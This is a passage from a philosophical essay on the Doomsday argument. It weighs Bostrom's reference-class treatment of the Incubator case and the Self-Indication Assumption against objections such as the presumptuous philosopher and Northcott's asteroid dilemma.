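Bostrom allows a person in the Incubator who has learned that they are in cell 7 to have a credence in tails of either 1/2 or 10/11. If we have the same freedom when we learn our birth ranks, we don't have to shift our credence towards FEW, and the Doomsday argument is inconclusive. But Bostrom has to explain how 1/2 can be allowed, because applying Bayes' theorem to the morning credences seems to give 10/11.

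### Morning and afternoon

His explanation is that in the afternoon you lose a piece of information as well as gaining one. In the morning you know that you don't know your cell number. Once you have seen the number, you no longer know this, because it is no longer true. Losing such information is usually harmless, but Bostrom thinks you may treat the loss as relevant in the Incubator, because the evidence there is about who you are and what time it is.

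SSA can't take the loss into account because it concerns only which observer you are, and you are the same observer all day. Bostrom therefore turns to the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), which applies the rule to observer-moments, or brief time-segments of an observer's life. Each observer-moment should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

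He then sorts the observer-moments in the dungeon into three classes. The first contains everybody's morning moments. The second contains afternoon moments in cells 1 to 10, when people know their cell number but not how the coin fell. The third contains afternoon moments in cells 11 to 100, when people can work out that it fell heads. If it is afternoon and you are in cell 7, one tenth of your class is in cell 7 whichever way the coin fell, because the ninety extra people don't belong to it. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and your credence in tails stays at 1/2.

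The table compares this choice with two others, counting each person's morning as one moment and their afternoon as another.

| Reference class for an afternoon moment in cell 7 | Its share of the class if tails | Its share if heads | Credence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observer-moments | 1/20 | 1/200 | 10/11 |
| Afternoon moments in cells 1 to 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Only itself | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

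Bostrom says none of this breaks the rules of Bayesian updating. You formed your morning credences on the unstated assumption that it was morning, so you can't carry them over into the afternoon.

In the Doomsday argument, we correspond to the people in cells 1 to 10. We know our ranks but can't tell whether FEW or MANY is true, whereas anyone with a rank above 200 billion would know that MANY is true. Bostrom thinks we differ from the people of the distant future at least as much as his classes in the dungeon differ from one another. If we leave those people out of our class, premise 3 fails, and we keep the credence in FEW that ordinary evidence gave us.

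### Back to the amnesia chamber

This seems to conflict with the amnesia chamber, where Bostrom treated the order in which you learn things as irrelevant. He can keep that claim, because someone who leaves the chamber joins the same reference class as everyone who was never inside, and none of them has to shift. But he has to give up the inference from your credences in the chamber to the ones you should have outside it. He does warn, while criticizing Sowers, that the chamber only makes a shift appear necessary.

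But much of the chamber's force against Sowers depended on that step. For someone in the chamber, Sowers's probability of 1 for a rank of 200 billion or lower, given MANY, is indefensible. But for someone who already knows their rank, Bostrom's preferred classes give the same probability, because everyone in that person's class has a rank of 200 billion or lower. Sowers was writing about people who know the date, so for real people, he and Bostrom can agree on the number and disagree only about the reason for it.

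People who do start out ignorant also face a problem. In the morning your credence in heads is 1/2, and you see a 45 percent chance of being in a cell above 10, which would make you certain of heads. If a low number would leave you at 1/2, your expected credence in heads for the afternoon is 0.725. You expect to become more confident of heads, yet you don't raise your credence now. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese* in 2024, makes this objection to a similar view and compares it to a game of "heads I win, tails we're even". Bostrom had called the same pattern incoherent when he discussed the chamber.

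A bookmaker could profit from this change of mind. He could offer you a bet that pays $11 if the coin fell tails and refunds your stake if your cell number is above 10. In the morning, your credence in tails given a number of 10 or below is 10/11, so $10 is a fair price. In the afternoon, if you are in cell 7, you would sell the bet back for $5.50 and lose $4.50 however the coin fell. If your number were above 10, you would break even. Bostrom's point about lost information explains why you changed your mind, but it doesn't prevent the loss.

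People who have always known roughly when they were born never made the morning bet, so nobody can exploit them in this way. We can therefore decline to shift more comfortably than someone with amnesia can. Bostrom can't easily use this defence, because it makes the order of learning matter after all.

### Is the choice of class arbitrary?

Bostrom suspects that the ordinary requirements of rationality don't single out one reference class. He compares this with prior credences in general, where most people accept some subjectivity. He still requires a reference class to avoid arbitrariness and to support the inferences that scientists and everyone else normally make.

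We can test his choice against that requirement. Suppose a hundred people are in a hundred cells however the coin lands. If it lands tails, all the cells are blue, and if it lands heads, ten are blue and ninety are red. You look outside and see blue. In a thousand repetitions, about 50,000 people would see blue after tails and about 5,000 after heads, so your credence in tails should clearly be 10/11. But anyone who sees red can work out that the coin landed heads. If that were enough to put them in a separate class, everyone left in your class would see blue either way, and your credence would have to stay at 1/2.

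So we can't exclude people just because they can work out the answer. Bostrom could reject the split here because it ruins an ordinary inference, but then he needs another reason to make the split in the Incubator. The most obvious difference between the cases is that the number of people depends on the coin only in the Incubator.

### Existence as evidence

The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, deals with that difference directly. It is the rule that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In its usual form, the boost is proportional to the number of observers:

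P(total is N | I exist) ∝ N × P(total is N)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". Birth rank then brings in the familiar likelihood of 1/N:

P(total is N | I exist and have this rank) ∝ 1/N × N × P(total is N) = P(total is N)

Under SIA, if you start with even odds, your existence makes them 1,000 to 1 in favour of MANY, and your birth rank makes them even again. In the Incubator, your credence in heads should be 10/11 when you wake up and 1/2 once you know that you are in cell 7. SIA therefore contradicts the last clause of premise 4, that the mere fact of existing does not alter your credences in FEW and MANY.

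According to Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Dennis Dieks made the first version of this move in 1992. Kopf, Krtous and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. Adams identified Dieks's model with Sowers's thought experiment, but left the Doomsday argument unresolved because other philosophers dispute Dieks's refutation.

A version of the stopwatch case with definite numbers shows how a sample can be random and still leave your credence unchanged. The urn holds either ten balls or a million, with equal priors. You take out a ball each minute as before, but a random device has already picked which minute counts, with each minute from 1 to 1,000,000 equally likely. When that minute comes, you reach into the urn.

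With a million balls, you are certain to find one. With ten, you find one only if the device picked one of the first ten minutes, which has a probability of 0.00001. So if a ball comes out at all, your credence in the small urn should fall from 0.5 to about 0.00001. Then you read the number, and it is 7. Given that a ball came out, number 7 had a chance of 1/10 if the urn is small and 1/1,000,000 if it is large, so the odds move back by a factor of 100,000:

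P(small | ball 7) / P(large | ball 7) = (0.00001 × 1/10) / (1 × 1/1,000,000) = 1

| What you know | Credence in the small urn, counting the first step | Credence in the small urn under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the set-up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A ball came out (you exist) | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| It is number 7 (your birth rank) | 0.5 | 0.99999 |

The ball is a random sample here, since every ball in the urn had the same chance of being the one that counted. Sowers can therefore reach his conclusion without his claim about sampling. SSA leaves out the first step because it treats your existence as given and concerns only which of the existing people you are.

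Whether to include the first step depends on whether existing is like finding a ball when you might have found an empty urn. Olum illustrates the choice with an experimenter who tosses a coin and puts ten volunteers in separate numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she chooses everyone at random from a very large pool, being chosen should make you 99 percent confident of tails, and finding that your room number is ten or lower should return your confidence to 50 percent. If she had promised to include you however the coin landed, you learn nothing from being chosen, and a room number of ten or lower should make you 99 percent confident of heads.

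Olum thinks our situation is like the random choice, where everybody in a room can reason in the same way. The promise treats you as special, and most of the thousand people can't have had one. To apply the promise to the real world, you would have to believe that your existence was guaranteed and that most other people's was not. This is a strong argument against the promise as a model. A defender of SSA can answer that nobody was in a waiting room before they were born, so neither version describes how people come to exist.

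SIA also makes the choice of reference class much less important. In another of Olum's examples, God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. If you find that you are human, SSA gives heads a probability of 0.99 if you count chimpanzees as observers and 1/2 if you don't. Under SIA, counting the chimpanzees raises the chance that you exist given tails by the same factor that it lowers the chance that you are human if you do exist, so the probability of heads is 1/2 either way.

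### Without the Self-Indication Assumption

Dieks denies that he needs SIA. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), he calls the Doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates a prior to a posterior without determining either. In *Reasoning about the future* (2007), he adds that our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already take the date into account. An astronomer's estimate of an impact next century is useful to us only because we know that next century hasn't happened yet. If you forgot the date, your credences should change drastically, and learning it again should change them back.

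On this view, someone in the amnesia chamber should not start with even odds merely because people outside do. In his online list of papers, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom calls Dieks "a closet supporter of SIA" because the adjusted priors have to match the ones SIA would give. Bostrom is right about the numbers, but Dieks justifies them by what people outside the chamber already know, so Dieks doesn't have to assume that one's existence is evidence for larger populations.

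The newest defence of a conclusion like Sowers's also doesn't need a separate shift. Brewer and colleagues treat a person's birth rank as part of the description of that person. For someone they call Alice, with rank k, the probability that exactly such a person exists is a small number ε if at least k humans ever live, and zero otherwise. The total exceeds k under both FEW and MANY, so the likelihood is the same and the odds don't change. Describing Alice without her rank would introduce a factor of N, because she could have any of N ranks, but adding her rank would introduce a factor of 1/N that cancels it. Alice can also repeat the calculation for the whole genus *Homo*, where her rank is higher, without getting a conflicting result. This is a better argument for Sowers's conclusion than the equivalence that Bostrom rejected.

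A related objection is that you could not have been born at any other time, since somebody born to other parents in another century would not have been you. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends SIA but rejects this objection. It imagines a poker player who believes that everything happens by necessity and is dealt ten royal flushes in a row. You would still suspect cheating, because even something that had to happen can be improbable given what you knew. This is a good answer to the claim about necessity, but it doesn't answer Sober, who could point out that a shuffled pack is a chance process and that history has nothing like it. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* lists SIA as one rebuttal and the complaint that birth rank has no causal connection with real dangers as another, and treats the debate as unsettled.

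### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have ruled out all but two theories of the cosmos, which they consider equally probable. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers and T2 a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times more probable than T1. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a proof that SIA is absurd.

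The case is a bigger problem for SIA than the Doomsday argument is, because nothing cancels the boost SIA gives to hypotheses with more observers. In the Doomsday argument, knowing our approximate rank among humans cancels it, but nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the cosmos.

Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories had equal priors, but he doubts they should. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he offers ten million. Your credence that he will pay must therefore fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps we should likewise distrust theories of enormous universes in proportion to their size.

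Bostrom and Ćirković answer that simplicity in science means having few independent assumptions, not positing little matter, and that cosmologists show no preference for small universes. They also change the example so that the two theories agree about the size of the cosmos and differ only in how densely observers populate it, which makes a penalty for size irrelevant. In this version, the philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the more populous theory, loses, and confidently makes the same bet when the experiment is repeated. One could penalise theories for the number of observers instead, but that would cancel SIA and bring the Doomsday argument back.

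I think Olum's analogy does fail, as strangers have a motive to exaggerate and universes don't.

 

The better defence of SIA is that SSA, its rival, has the same problem. In a case from *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, archaeologists find strong evidence that there were quadrillions of prehistoric people. Under SSA, a philosopher could dismiss their data, because if so many people had come before us, we would be very unlikely to live this late. Defenders of SSA could leave prehistoric people out of the reference class, but they would need a reason other than avoiding this result. The paper also points out that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so even its supporters have reason to let the physicists do their experiment.

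### Extinction risk and the asteroid

Under both SIA and Bostrom's choice of classes, your credence in FEW depends on the evidence about nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroids and other hazards, and considering your birth rank doesn't change it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, as of March 2026. The Doomsday argument's shift would raise that estimate to 98 percent if survival would mean a thousand times as many people in total. Without the shift, the estimate depends only on the evidence for it.

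Estimates like that are so uncertain that a large correction may not seem outrageous. Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, imagines a case without that uncertainty. Astronomers discover an asteroid that will reach Earth in a few days. Well-established science gives it a 0.5 chance of hitting us, a hit would kill everyone, and nobody can stop it. Either the Doomsday argument changes the 0.5, against the best available science, or it leaves the probability unchanged and adds nothing.

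Northcott says that the argument would lower the 0.5 probability of a hit, because it predicts that humanity will last much longer than a few days. The standard calculation raises it. The total number of humans is about 60 billion if the asteroid hits and larger if it misses, so a low birth rank always raises the probability of a hit. With 200 trillion people after a miss, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9997. Even with only 200 billion, it rises to 0.77. Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* describes a device that will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even and secure our future for millions of years if it is odd. After the shift, the digit is almost certainly even, so doom is again the more probable outcome.

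Northcott's dilemma still holds after the correction, and so do his variations on it. In one, a second asteroid is heading for Mars, with the same measurements and the same 0.5 chance of impact. The shift changes the probability for Earth but not for Mars, although the physical evidence is identical. In another, our survival depends on a single quantum event with two equally probable outcomes. Anyone who keeps the shift has to reject the probability that a well-confirmed law of physics gives.

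The one way Northcott allows to avoid the conclusion is to use the Doomsday argument to set our priors before any empirical evidence comes in. The evidence might then overwhelm the argument, as he thinks it would with the asteroid. But he grants that the order doesn't change the arithmetic, and in the standard calculation the factor in favour of a hit still applies after the astronomers' measurements are included.

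SIA removes that factor and gives exactly 0.5. Bostrom's theory allows 0.5 but doesn't require it, because someone who puts all observer-moments in one reference class could still tell the astronomers that a hit is practically certain. Bostrom and Ćirković say that one is free to reject the assumptions behind such a conclusion, and arguably ought to, but merely being free to reject them is not enough in the asteroid case.
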